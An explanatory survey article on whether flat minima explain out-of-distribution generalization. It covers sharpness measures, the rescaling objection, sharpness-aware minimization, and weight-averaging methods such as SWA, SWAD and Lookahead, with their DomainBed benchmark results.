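# Flat minima and out-of-distribution generalization: flatness measures, weight averaging and the evidence that gains carry over

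## Flat minima, weight averaging and distribution shift

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights that fits the training data well and still does so if the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the same small change makes the fit much worse. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that networks at flat minima do better on new data. For most of the idea's history, "new data" meant in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data, such as more photographs from the same collection. Since 2021, researchers have also applied the idea to out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs.

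Researchers look for flat minima mainly by training a network to improve a defined measure of flatness, or by averaging the weights of several networks into one, which tends to give a flatter solution. Both methods have raised accuracy on out-of-distribution benchmarks. It is less clear whether flatness causes these gains, and the answer depends on what "flat" means and how the new data differ from the training data.

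### The loss and its curvature

A network computes an output f(x; w) from an input x and a long list of weights w. Its training loss is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Once the data are fixed, the loss L depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight and the loss as height. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves downhill by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, on a small batch of examples and moving the weights the opposite way. Training that minimizes only the average loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A modern network has millions of weights, so many minima reach almost the same training loss, but some do much better than others on test data. Flatness is one proposed way to predict which ones will.

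Its opposite, sharpness, is easier to write down. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations δ of the weights up to a fixed size ρ:

S_max(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Average-case sharpness replaces the maximum with a mean over random perturbations, usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ on every weight:

S_avg(w) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with δ ~ N(0, ρ²I)

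For small ρ, both sharpness measures reduce to properties of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, worst-case sharpness is therefore about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue, and average-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

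These measures can disagree. Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 100 and 1 along its two directions, and another has 60 and 60. With ρ = 0.1, worst-case sharpness is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Average-case sharpness is 0.505 and 0.6, which reverses the order. (The average can exceed the maximum because noise on every weight usually adds up to a perturbation longer than ρ.)

Real networks have curvature as lopsided as the first of these minima. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data and sat in far sharper minima. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes,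 test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. Worst-case sharpness, the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the weights, was about 13% with small batches and 422% with large ones. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a subspace of about 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat in most other directions. The experiment did much to revive interest in flatness, but it found only a correlation, since the batch size could have changed other things about the networks too.

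### The rescaling objection

A year later, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes. Most networks use rectified units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply the weights going into such a unit by a positive number α and divide the weights coming out of it by α, the two changes cancel.

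A network with two weights shows how rescaling can change sharpness without changing the function. Let the network compute w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and let it have one training example, x = 1 with target 1. For positive w₁ the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly, and so do (3, 1/3), which come from multiplying w₁ by α = 3 and dividing w₂ by α. Both networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error on any data. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at (1, 1) and 18.2 at (3, 1/3), and with ρ = 0.1, worst-case sharpness rises from about 0.02 to about 0.09. At (10, 0.1), which gives the same function again, the eigenvalue is 200. The trace equals the largest eigenvalue in this example, so average-case sharpness rises too.

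Dinh and colleagues proved the general version for rectified networks with one hidden layer. For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, other parameters compute exactly the same function but make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's older definition measures flatness by the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays roughly constant. Dinh and colleagues showed that this region has infinite volume around every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by that definition.

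It is debatable how much this damages the flatness hypothesis. Researchers don't normally multiply one layer's weights by ten after training, and sharpness may well correlate with test error in ordinarily trained networks, as it did in those Keskar and colleagues trained. But sharpness alone cannot explain test error if one can change the sharpness at will without changing the error.

Adaptive sharpness is the usual repair. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measured each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it acts on:

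max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where the division goes weight by weight. The limit now applies to percentage changes. In the two-weight example, the worst perturbation with ρ = 0.1 raises both weights by about 7%. That takes their product from 1 to 1.146 and the loss to 0.021, whether the starting point is (1, 1) or (3, 1/3). Kwon and colleagues proved that the same holds for any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who doubt that flatness predicts OOD accuracy at all, confirmed that the repair also works for the average-case version and covers the rescalings possible in modern residual networks and transformers.

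Multiplying a classifier's final outputs by a positive constant can still change its adaptive sharpness, even though this alters only the classifier's confidence and not which class it picks. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, scaling up its outputs pushes both the usual training loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Some studies therefore divide the outputs by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness.

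Researchers mostly compare sharpness measures using the Kendall rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the sharpness measure and the error rank the two in the same order, and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The average over all pairs is τ, which ranges from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always the same).

Kwon and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and ranked the resulting networks by the gap between training and test performance. Plain worst-case sharpness had a Kendall's τ of 0.174 with this gap, which means it put about 59% of pairs of networks in the right order. Adaptive sharpness had a τ of 0.636, or about 82% of pairs. Among networks that differed only in dropout, however, the adaptive measure had a slightly negative correlation with the gap and the plain measure a slightly positive one. All of these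 results are for in-distribution test data.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

If sharp minima are bad, one can train against them directly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of almost the same name, minimizes the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly would take a search at every training step. SAM settles for a guess:

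1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch, and climb a distance ρ along it, to ŵ = w + ρ · g/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at ŵ.
3. Go back to w, and take the ordinary downhill step from there with the second gradient: w ← w − η∇L(ŵ), where η is the learning rate.

The method makes two approximations: it treats the loss as linear when choosing the direction to climb, and it ignores how ŵ changes with w. When Foret and colleagues accounted for that change, the results got worse, which surprised them.

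Two loss basins with a single weight, a sharp one (L = 50w²) and a flat one (L = 0.5w²), show the effect of SAM's uphill step. At w = 0.02, their slopes are 2 and 0.02. With ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues found to be a solid default, SAM climbs to 0.07 and uses the slopes there, which are 7 and 0.07. The difference matters more right next to the minimum, where ordinary gradients approach zero but SAM's stay near 5 in the sharp basin and 0.05 in the flat one. The weight can therefore settle in the flat basin, while in the sharp one the updates keep carrying it past the minimum.

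SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Most later variants also compute two, according to the comparison in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024). An exception is LookSAM, which computes the second gradient only every few steps and reuses part of it in between. To keep the comparison with SAM fair, Foret and colleagues let the networks without it train for twice as many passes over the data. SAM still lowered the test error of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, from 2.2% to 1.6%.

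### Stochastic weight averaging

Weight averaging is a less direct approach that averages the corresponding parameters of several networks to form one network, so some papers call it a parameter ensemble. A prediction ensemble instead keeps all the networks, runs each on every input and averages their outputs, so ten networks need ten times as much computation per input as one. An averaged network needs only as much as a single network.

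Averaging the points that an optimizer visits goes back to work by David Ruppert and Boris Polyak around 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, turned it into a recipe for neural networks, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). One trains a network as usual, for the whole training budget or for perhaps three quarters of it. Then one continues with a learning rate that stays high, or that falls and jumps back up in cycles, so that the weights keep moving around the low region and never settle. At the end of each cycle, or after each pass over the data if the rate is constant, one adds the current weights to a running average:

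w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of networks already in the average. Networks with batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network, need one further pass over the data, because the stored means and variances belong to the individual networks and do not fit the average.

Izmailov and colleagues explain the benefit of weight averaging geometrically. They plotted the loss in a plane through three points of a training run and found that the points lay around the edge of a low-loss region whose middle SGD never reached. Averaging such points gives weights inside the region. The error also rose more slowly in random directions from the averaged weights than from the SGD weights. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD network but a lower test error, by more than 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

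A gain from weight averaging is not by itself evidence that flatness helps, because SGD's steps are noisy and averaging cancels noise whatever the shape of the basin. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging along a training run on seven large tasks, from translation to medical imaging, against carefully tuned baselines. On average, the averaged networks reached a target score in 78% of the steps the baselines needed, which would save about 15% of the computing time. Final scores improved on every task, but mostly by very little. Throughout training, the averaged network performed much like one whose learning rate had already been lowered, which explains the speed-up without invoking flat minima. However, averaging could not fully replace lowering the learning rate.

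### Why flatness might survive a shift

The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss landscape resembles the training landscape but is shifted slightly to one side, an idea that Keskar and colleagues sketched and Izmailov and colleagues partly observed. Weights at the bottom of a training basin are then a little way up the wall of the corresponding test basin. Narrow basins have steeper walls, so the same shift raises test loss more in a narrow basin than in a wide one.

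For example, the two basins from before both have their minimum at w = 0 with a training loss of zero, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. If the test landscape is the same but displaced by 0.1, the loss at w = 0 rises to 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the sharp basin but only to 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 in the flat one, a hundred times less.

The argument for flat minima looks even stronger for OOD data, because the training and test loss landscapes should be further apart. For this reason, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) conjectured that flat minima have a larger advantage under domain shift than in-distribution. Their method, *SWAD*, averages weights from a single training run.

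But a shift can change the height of the loss landscape as well as its position. Suppose it also raises the lowest loss in the flat basin by 0.6 and leaves the lowest loss in the sharp basin unchanged. The flat minimum now has a test loss of 0.605, which is worse than the sharp minimum's 0.5. No measurement on the training data could have predicted this, since the lowest loss in both basins was zero there. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) makes the related objection that flatness does not act on the shift itself, so part of the OOD error remains uncontrolled.

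The picture also depends on the displacement being the same size in both basins, which brings back the rescaling problem. If the sharp basin's weight is measured in units a tenth as large, 50w² becomes 0.5v², with v = 10w, and the basin looks exactly as flat as the other. But the displacement of 0.1 also becomes a displacement of 1, so the loss still rises by 0.5. A network's protection depends on how low its curvature is relative to how far the shift moves the landscape, and that distance is unknown before the test data arrive. Flatness therefore helps with shifts that act like a displacement of roughly equal size everywhere. Whether real shifts behave this way has to be tested experimentally.

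### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shifts come in at least two kinds. A diversity shift changes which inputs occur but keeps the relation between input and label the same. For example, a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the correct label is still "dog". A correlation shift changes how the label relates to at least one feature that a network may have learned to rely on. The standard example is Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits appear in two colours. The colour predicts the label most of the time during training, and the association reverses at test time.

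The distinction comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, who also made it measurable. They set aside the features that determine the label, such as the shape of a digit, and look at the rest. Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Features z that occur in only one of the two make up a set S, and features that occur in both make up a set T. Then:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

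correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If the feature is style, and the training set contains only photographs and the test set only sketches, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. Suppose instead that red and green are equally common in both sets, but 90% of red training examples have label 1 and only 10% of red test examples do, with these percentages reversed for green. Diversity shift is then 0 and correlation shift is 0.8.

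The features in real images aren't known in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training examples from test examples and apply the formulas to the features it learns. By their estimates, most OOD datasets are dominated by one of the two kinds of shift, and most methods that beat ERM did so on only one of the two groups of datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, adopts the same division and treats diversity shift as a generalization of the older notion of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the labels given the inputs do not.

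A correlation shift is the natural way for the loss to rise throughout a basin, even at its minimum. A network that uses only the colour, not the digit, is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time after the correlation between colour and label reverses. Slightly different weights still give a network that relies on colour, so a wide basin doesn't help. The displacement picture is more likely to hold under a diversity shift, but it isn't guaranteed to.

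### DomainBed

Most of the evidence on flatness and OOD accuracy comes from domain generalization, in which a network trains on several source domains, such as photos and cartoons, and is tested on an unseen one, such as sketches. By 2020 the field had dozens of methods, but their results were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. Research on flatness generally uses five of its datasets. The last column gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of plain ERM on unseen domains in that paper.

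| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product images, real photographs | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2 |

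The protocol holds out each domain in turn, fine-tunes an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the remaining domains, and tests it on the held-out one. The dataset's score is the average across held-out domains. For each method, the protocol tries 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and it repeats the whole procedure three times with new random choices.

The experimenter then has to pick one of the 20 networks, and the selection rule matters a good deal. The standard rule uses only source data. It sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on those images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried an "oracle" rule that uses images from the test domain, which no one would have in practice. On TerraIncognita, the oracle raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% with no change to training. A method selected with test-domain images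 therefore can't be fairly compared with one selected without them.

Under equal conditions, none of the eight specialized methods in the first release beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM has therefore been the baseline ever since, and a consistent gain of two or three points is large for this field.

DomainBed originally had seven datasets. Flatness research tends to leave out two of them, both artificial variants of handwritten digits. One of these is Colored MNIST, the only dataset of the seven in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain. Ye and colleagues' estimates clearly place PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita under diversity shift. A higher average over the remaining five datasets is therefore evidence about generalization under diversity shift and leaves correlation shift almost untested.

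## SWAD: averaging the weights of one training run

SWAD, short for "stochastic weight averaging densely", introduced flatness to domain generalization in 2021. It adapts SWA to the short fine-tuning runs of DomainBed and changes neither the loss nor the network. Cha and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 66.9% on the five datasets, against 63.3% for ERM, which was a very large gain by the field's standards. About a quarter of the gain comes from an uneven comparison, but the rest is consistent with other groups' later results.

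### Why plain SWA fits the task badly

SWA saves a set of weights only occasionally, late in a long training run. A standard DomainBed run lasts only 5,000 iterations, each of which updates the weights on one batch. On DomainNet, the largest of the datasets, that is less than two passes through the data, so SWA would have almost no sets of weights to average. Even in longer runs, SWA typically averages fewer than ten. Cha and colleagues consider this too few to find the middle of a flat region for a ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights.

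On the small datasets, the problem is overfitting. A pass over the PACS training images takes 83 iterations, and ERM reaches its best validation accuracy in fewer than six passes, or within the first 500 iterations. On such datasets, the validation loss, measured on held-out images from the source domains, starts to rise after a few passes. If SWA averages over the last fifth of the run, it starts at iteration 4,000 and combines only networks that have already overfitted.

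### The averaging rule

SWAD averages the weights from every iteration between a start and an end point chosen using the validation loss. E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on are the validation losses at successive evaluations. The rule for choosing the two points has three settings: N_s = 3, N_e = 6, and a tolerance r of 1.2 on VLCS and 1.3 on the other datasets.

1. The average starts at the first evaluation s that none of the next N_s − 1 evaluations improves on: E_s = min(E_s, …, E_{s+N_s−1}).
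2. It ends at the first evaluation e that begins a run of N_e losses above r times the starting loss: min(E_e, …, E_{e+N_e−1}) > r · E_s. If no such run occurs, the average continues to the end of training.
3. The final network is the plain mean of the weights from all iterations between the two.

Suppose a run produces these validation losses, with r = 1.3:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
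|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The average can't start at evaluation 1 or 2, because the loss falls at the next evaluation each time. It starts at evaluation 3, where the loss is 0.50 and the next two losses are higher, at 0.52 and 0.55. The limit is then 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.65. The loss is still below the limit at evaluation 8, at 0.62, but evaluation 9 begins a run of six losses above it, from 0.66 to 0.72, so the average ends at evaluation 9. With an evaluation every 100 iterations, the average covers iterations 300 to 900, or about 600 sets of weights. Training has to continue to iteration 1,400 before the rule can fix the end point. If SWA averaged over the last fifth of the same run, it would use only weights from the stretch where the loss is 0.70 or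 more.

The tolerance is loose enough that most of the averaged networks in this example have a higher validation loss than the first one. Averaging continues until the loss has stayed 30% higher for a while.

Cha and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 iterations on most datasets, every 50 on VLCS and every 500 on DomainNet. This is two to six times as often as DomainBed does, and they report a total running time 1.07 to 1.27 times that of ERM. The learning rate stays constant at 0.00005. The batch normalization statistics stay frozen, so the averaged network doesn't need the extra pass over the data that SWA needs. The run produces only one average, so there is no checkpoint to choose at the end.

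### How flat the solutions are

Cha and colleagues motivate SWAD with theorems that tie flatness to the error on shifted data, and they also measured how flat its solutions are. They used average-case sharpness, with random perturbations of a fixed length instead of Gaussian noise. They preferred it to worst-case sharpness because random samples give an unbiased estimate of a mean, while the largest rise in loss among a few samples tends to fall below the true maximum. They did not scale the perturbations to the weights, so the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues applies in principle. It probably matters little here, since all the networks start from the same pretrained weights and train only briefly.

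The measurements used PACS, with each domain held out in turn and 100 random perturbations per estimate. SWAD had the smallest rise in loss in every comparison, on both the source domains and the unseen one. On average, SWA was the next flattest, followed by SAM and then ERM. The methods' average accuracies on DomainBed follow the same order, at 66.9% for SWAD, 65.6% for SWA, 64.5% for SAM and 63.3% for ERM. Cha and colleagues take this as further evidence that flatness causes the gains.

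A matching order across four methods is weak evidence, especially as the flatness figures come from one dataset. On VLCS, plain SWA scored 76.6%, below the published 77.5% for ERM. The flatness order also depends on the measure. In *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023) computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which corresponds to worst-case sharpness, and found 188 for ERM, 106 for SWAD and 38 for SAM. By that measure SAM is much flatter than SWAD, but it is less accurate, and they concluded that a low largest eigenvalue may not be the only explanation of good OOD accuracy. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a network can lie in a region with a few steep directions and little curvature in all the others.

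A network's position within the low-loss region may matter more than the curvature at that point. Cha and colleagues plotted the loss in a plane through the weights from iterations 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 of an ERM run. The three points lay at the edge of a low-loss region and their average lay near its centre, both for the training loss and for the loss on the unseen domain. In a similar plot, Zhang and colleagues found that the solutions from SAM, SWAD and their own method all lay inside the flat region on validation data from the source domains. On the unseen domain, SAM's solution lay at the edge, while SWAD's was still inside. These results are consistent with the idea that the test loss landscape is shifted relative to the training landscape, so that a point near the centre of the region is more likely to keep a low loss than one near the edge. However, each plot shows only a two-dimensional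 slice of a weight space with 23 million dimensions.

### The gain over ERM

The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains. Cha and colleagues quote the "published" figures from DomainBed. These figures average 63.3%, half a percentage point less than the DomainBed figures given earlier. The last column compares SWAD with Cha and colleagues' own rerun of ERM.

| Dataset | Published ERM | Rerun ERM | SWAD | Gain over rerun |
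|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 3.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 1.8 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 2.7 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points overall over the published ERM results. However, they trained on DomainNet for 15,000 iterations, three times as long as the published runs, because the network had not converged after 5,000. The longer training alone raised ERM's accuracy on DomainNet from 40.9% to 44.0%, which is more than half of SWAD's apparent gain on that dataset. Their ERM rerun also used a different hyperparameter search, with 396 training runs instead of about 4,100. SWAD's overall gain over this rerun, which trained for as long as SWAD did, is 2.7 points.

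The correction doesn't change SWAD's gain in the same direction on every dataset. On PACS, the ERM rerun did worse than the published ERM result, which makes SWAD's gain larger. Compared with the better of the two ERM figures on each dataset, SWAD is still ahead on all five, by an average of 2.4 points.

SWAD can also be added to other methods. Adding it to CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across the source domains, raised accuracy from 64.5% to 67.3%. That gain is probably inflated too, since the CORAL baseline comes from the shorter DomainNet runs.

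### Accuracy on seen and unseen domains

Better training tends to help on all data, so SWAD's gain on unseen domains might just reflect a better network overall. To test this, Cha and colleagues compared SWAD on PACS with methods known to improve ordinary generalization. They held out a fifth of the source images for in-domain testing, which left fewer for training and lowered SWAD's score on unseen domains to 87.1%.

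| Method | What it does | Seen domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | minimizes average training loss | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | blends pairs of images and their labels | 97.3 | 84.8 |
| CutMix | pastes part of one image into another | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| VAT | penalizes sensitivity to small input changes | 96.9 | 85.4 |
| Π-model | penalizes different outputs for two random versions of an image | 96.8 | 83.5 |
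| EMA | averages weights, favouring the most recent | 97.0 | 85.5 |
| SAM | minimizes the loss at a nearby bad perturbation | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| SWA | averages ten late sets of weights | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | averages every iteration in a chosen window | 97.7 | 87.1 |

Every method beat ERM on the seen domains, but on unseen domains CutMix scored 1.5 points below ERM and the Π-model 1.8 points below. CutMix nearly matched SWAD on seen domains but scored 3.3 points lower on unseen ones, so in-domain accuracy can't account for SWAD's advantage.

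The table gives less clear evidence about flatness. SAM is also designed to find flat minima, but its gain of 0.2 points on the unseen domain was not statistically significant. Only SWA and SWAD made significant gains there, so those gains could come from some other effect of averaging weights over a long stretch of training. The table also only weakly supports the conjecture that flat minima matter more under a distribution shift. SWAD gained more points on the unseen domain (1.8) than on the seen ones (1.1), but it removed about a third of the errors on the seen domains and only an eighth of those on the unseen one.

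### Which parts of the rule matter

Cha and colleagues also removed parts of SWAD one at a time on PACS and VLCS. SWA with a constant learning rate, averaging every hundredth iteration from 4,000 to 5,000, reached a mean accuracy of 81.6% on unseen domains. Averaging every iteration in that window raised this only to 81.7%. Averaging every hundredth iteration in a window where the validation loss is low gave 82.2%, and combining the two changes gave 83.0%.

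Continuing the average to iteration 5,000 instead of stopping it by the end rule left accuracy on PACS at 87.1% but lowered it on VLCS from 78.9% to 77.6%. Picking the window whose average had the best validation accuracy did worse than the simpler rule, at 82.4%. Cha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the validation set.

### Shifts outside DomainBed

SWAD doesn't need domain labels, so Cha and colleagues could also train on ImageNet and test on altered versions of it. For this experiment they dropped the validation rule and averaged the weights from every iteration in the last fifth of training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 76.5% with ERM to 77.0% with SWAD. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings, origami and tattoos, it rose from 36.7% to 38.8%. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects, the mean corruption error fell from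 57.6 to 55.7. SWA came between ERM and SWAD on every test.

Here the gains under a shift were larger than the gain without one, both in points and as a share of the errors. This fits the conjecture better than the PACS results do, but the comparison has no error bars.

The background challenge tests whether the network's prediction stays the same when an object is placed in front of a new background. It comes closest to a correlation shift, because certain backgrounds often appear with certain kinds of objects in training and the test breaks that link. SWAD raised the score from 8.7% to 11.8%, so the network still failed on almost nine in ten images.

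### The role of pretraining

DomainBed networks start from ImageNet pretraining, so some of their accuracy on unseen domains may come mostly from pretraining rather than from the training that the benchmark compares. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 on OfficeHome. This gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning the whole network. On PACS sketches, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, fine-tuning the whole network was far better.

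SWAD's average can include many early networks that are still close to the pretrained weights, so it could score well on OfficeHome just by preserving pretrained features. To reduce the influence of ImageNet labels, Yu and colleagues reran ten methods from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, and from random weights on the larger datasets. The methods' ranking changed, so a lead under the standard protocol may partly reflect how well a method keeps pretrained features.

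### A simpler average and its ensemble

The rule for choosing a window turned out to be mostly dispensable. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, started averaging at iteration 100 and never stopped:

ŵ_t = (w₁₀₀ + w₁₀₁ + … + w_t) / (t − 99)

They then picked the point t at which this moving average had the best validation accuracy. The method has none of SWAD's three settings and needs no extra evaluations. It averaged 66.5% on DomainBed, compared with 66.9% for SWAD and 64.0% for their own ERM runs, which also had 15,000 iterations on DomainNet. The 2.5-point gain over ERM is close to SWAD's corrected gain. In tests on PACS and TerraIncognita, starting the averaging later mostly lowered accuracy, which agrees with Cha and colleagues' finding that moving the window earlier helped.

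SWAD needs a careful rule partly because it relies on the validation loss of the network in training, and that network's accuracy on unseen domains fluctuates between evaluations. The moving average's accuracy is much steadier. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation, within each run, between validation accuracy on the source domains and test accuracy on the unseen one. Averaging raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.90 with one TerraIncognita location held out, and from 0.03 to 0.52 with another. In some cases the correlation fell, such as from 0.09 to −0.38 with photos held out on PACS. Even with averaging, validation accuracy remained a poor guide for choosing between separate runs.

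Since separate runs still differed, Arpit and colleagues also built an "ensemble of averages", which combines the predictions of six moving-average models, one from each run. The table compares average percentage accuracy on the five datasets for three pretrained networks. The ordinary ensemble also has six members, but without weight averaging.

| Pretrained network | ERM | Moving average | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble of averages |
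|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, 1 billion images | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion images | 70.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

The gain from the moving average was 2.5 points for the weakest network and 5.0 points for the strongest, so better pretraining did not make averaging redundant.

Arpit and colleagues explain these gains without flatness. For the usual classification loss, the expected loss of a single network splits into two parts:

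expected loss of one network = loss of the ensemble + average disagreement with the ensemble

Here the ensemble is an ideal one with unlimited members, and disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The ensemble is therefore at least as good as its average member on any test data, shifted or not. To connect this with weight averaging, they expand the outputs f of T networks around their mean weights ŵ:

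(1/T) Σ f(w_t) ≈ f(ŵ) + (1/2T) Σ (w_t − ŵ)ᵀ ∇²f(ŵ) (w_t − ŵ)

The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. If the remaining term is small, the averaged network gives nearly the same output as an ensemble of the networks in the average. On 1,000 images from an unseen TerraIncognita location, this term clustered around zero while the outputs varied widely.

This account has one clear advantage over flatness, because an ordinary ensemble of six ResNet-50s scored 66.8%, practically the same as SWAD, without having a single set of weights that could be in a flat minimum. However, the moving average combines thousands of networks and did no better on ResNet-50 than the six independent ones. Arpit and colleagues infer that networks from one run are much less diverse than networks from separate runs. But the moving average beat the ordinary ensemble with the two stronger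 pretrained networks, which is harder to explain if the networks it averages are less diverse.

The formula also gives a reason to expect little from averaging under a correlation shift. Averaging removes disagreement between networks but leaves the errors they share. If every network in the average relies on the same misleading colour, the average will make the same errors they do.

Averaging also improved accuracy when there was no shift. Arpit and colleagues merged all the OfficeHome domains and split the images at random into training and test sets. The moving average raised test accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 4.0 points on unseen domains. On PACS it gained 2.4 points without a shift and 3.1 with one. If averaging works because of flatness, the OfficeHome result contradicts the idea that flatness helps more under a shift.

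### Larger learning rates

Averaging can help more when the averaged networks differ, and at SWAD's small learning rate they differ little. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a network for 15 steps from the same starting point, one at the usual learning rate of 0.00005 and the other at ten times that rate. On unseen data, the predictions of the copy trained at the higher rate differed from the original network's about four times as often as those of the other copy.

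Simply raising the learning rate fails, because training no longer converges. On PACS, ERM fell from 83.0% to 75.4% in their runs, and SWAD reached only 82.9% at the higher rate. They turned instead to an existing training scheme called Lookahead, which keeps a slow and a fast set of weights:

1. Copy the slow weights into the fast ones.
2. Train the fast weights for 15 steps at the high learning rate.
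3. Move the slow weights 5% of the way towards the fast ones, and repeat.

SWAD averages weights from a training run without changing the run itself. Lookahead feeds each average back into training, so the fast weights can move far and still return to a good region every 15 steps. It takes the same total number of steps as ERM. On PACS, Lookahead reached 88.1% accuracy. The high learning rate was essential, since the same 5% step at the usual rate gave only 82.2%.

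Across DomainBed, Lookahead averaged 67.1%, just ahead of SWAD. Two variants reached 67.7%: one moves the slow weights towards the mean of the 15 fast steps, and the other penalizes the distance between the fast weights and the average of earlier ones. Most of their lead over SWAD comes from TerraIncognita, where they scored 53.0% and 53.6% against SWAD's 50.0%. An ensemble of three runs reached 68.7%. When models trained on video game images had to label every pixel of real street scenes, Lookahead raised the average score on three datasets from 27.4% to 39.6%.

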